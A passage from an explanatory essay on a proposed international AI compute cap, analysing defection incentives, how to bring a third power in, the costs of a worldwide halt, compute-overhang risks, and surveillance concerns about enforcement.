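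The agreement could collapse well before month 18. If A and B both expect it to end then, each gains by secretly restarting a little earlier. If a restart stays hidden for three months, A has reason to restart in month 15, so B has reason to restart before that, and so on back towards the beginning. If each would notice the other's restart at once, restarting early gains very little, and the agreement can last the full 18 months.

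A and B would do better to persuade C to join. Suppose C values winning the race at 100 and has a probability *p* of winning. Sanctions for staying out would lower its payoff by 15, while joining would bring it chips and security worth 10. C stays out if 100*p* − 15 is more than 10, that is, if *p* is above 25%.

If C expects A and B to keep to the cap whatever it does, it may put *p* at 60% and stay out. The more faithfully they comply, the better C's chances. If C believes they will resume before it can overtake them, *p* might fall to 10%, and C joins. The threat to resume therefore holds the agreement together if C believes it, because C joins and A and B never have to resume. If C doesn't believe it and stays out, A and B have an expected end date for their agreement, which begins to unravel.

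Chip controls are a safer way to keep *p* low because they don't require A and B to threaten to break their own agreement. If controls cut *p* to 20%, C joins even when it expects the cap to last forever. This works only while A and B control the chip supply and C can't make up the difference with better algorithms. C would also have less reason to stay out if it expected to lose control of its own AI, because it would then value winning at much less than 100.

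Under Plan A, a third power would be a problem even if it joined the agreement. Forethought imagines Europe catching up, with some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy all of Europe's chips only with China's help. If Europe and China cheated together, the United States could not stop them.

### What worldwide restraint would cost

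A halt that worked would also deny people the benefits of better AI, such as medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, 30 million more people would die during a ten-year delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be almost 4 points.

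Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, could accept either loss if the delay removed most of that risk. Someone who puts it at 1% could accept only the smaller one. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, unless a halt became permanent and they never got the benefits. The calculation also assumes that people would use the extra years to make AI safer, which a treaty can't guarantee.

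A long halt could also make the next race more dangerous. Under Plan A, progress in software nearly stops while factories keep making chips. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

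How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the stockpile could create the explosion that the deal was meant to prevent. Forethought leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy expensive ones. However, software is easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit from every improvement. A freeze might also push developers towards smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

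The third drawback is the power that enforcement gives to whoever carries it out. Plan A would let governments see most of what passes through AI systems. It guarantees private computing, where nobody stores users' data, on only 100,000 of the world's more than 100 billion H100-equivalents, or about one in a million. If most business and politics ran on AI, governments could watch nearly everything. According to an author's reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would still work with far more private computing, and surveillance would be worse in a world where fewer companies and countries had frontier AI.

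Another, more pessimistic commenter on the post argued that for any plan that protects the public from its enforcers, there is a nearly identical plan without the protection, which the enforcers would prefer. The United States and China could agree to inspect each other's data centres but drop the privacy rules, since neither needs those rules to trust the other.

A limit on computing power is harder to abuse than a rule based on subjective risk assessments. The AI Futures Project notes that the limit applies to all frontier companies equally, whereas a government could use a risk assessment to punish a company it disliked. The project's researchers consider the risk-based rule ideal for safety, but it also gives officials the most discretion.
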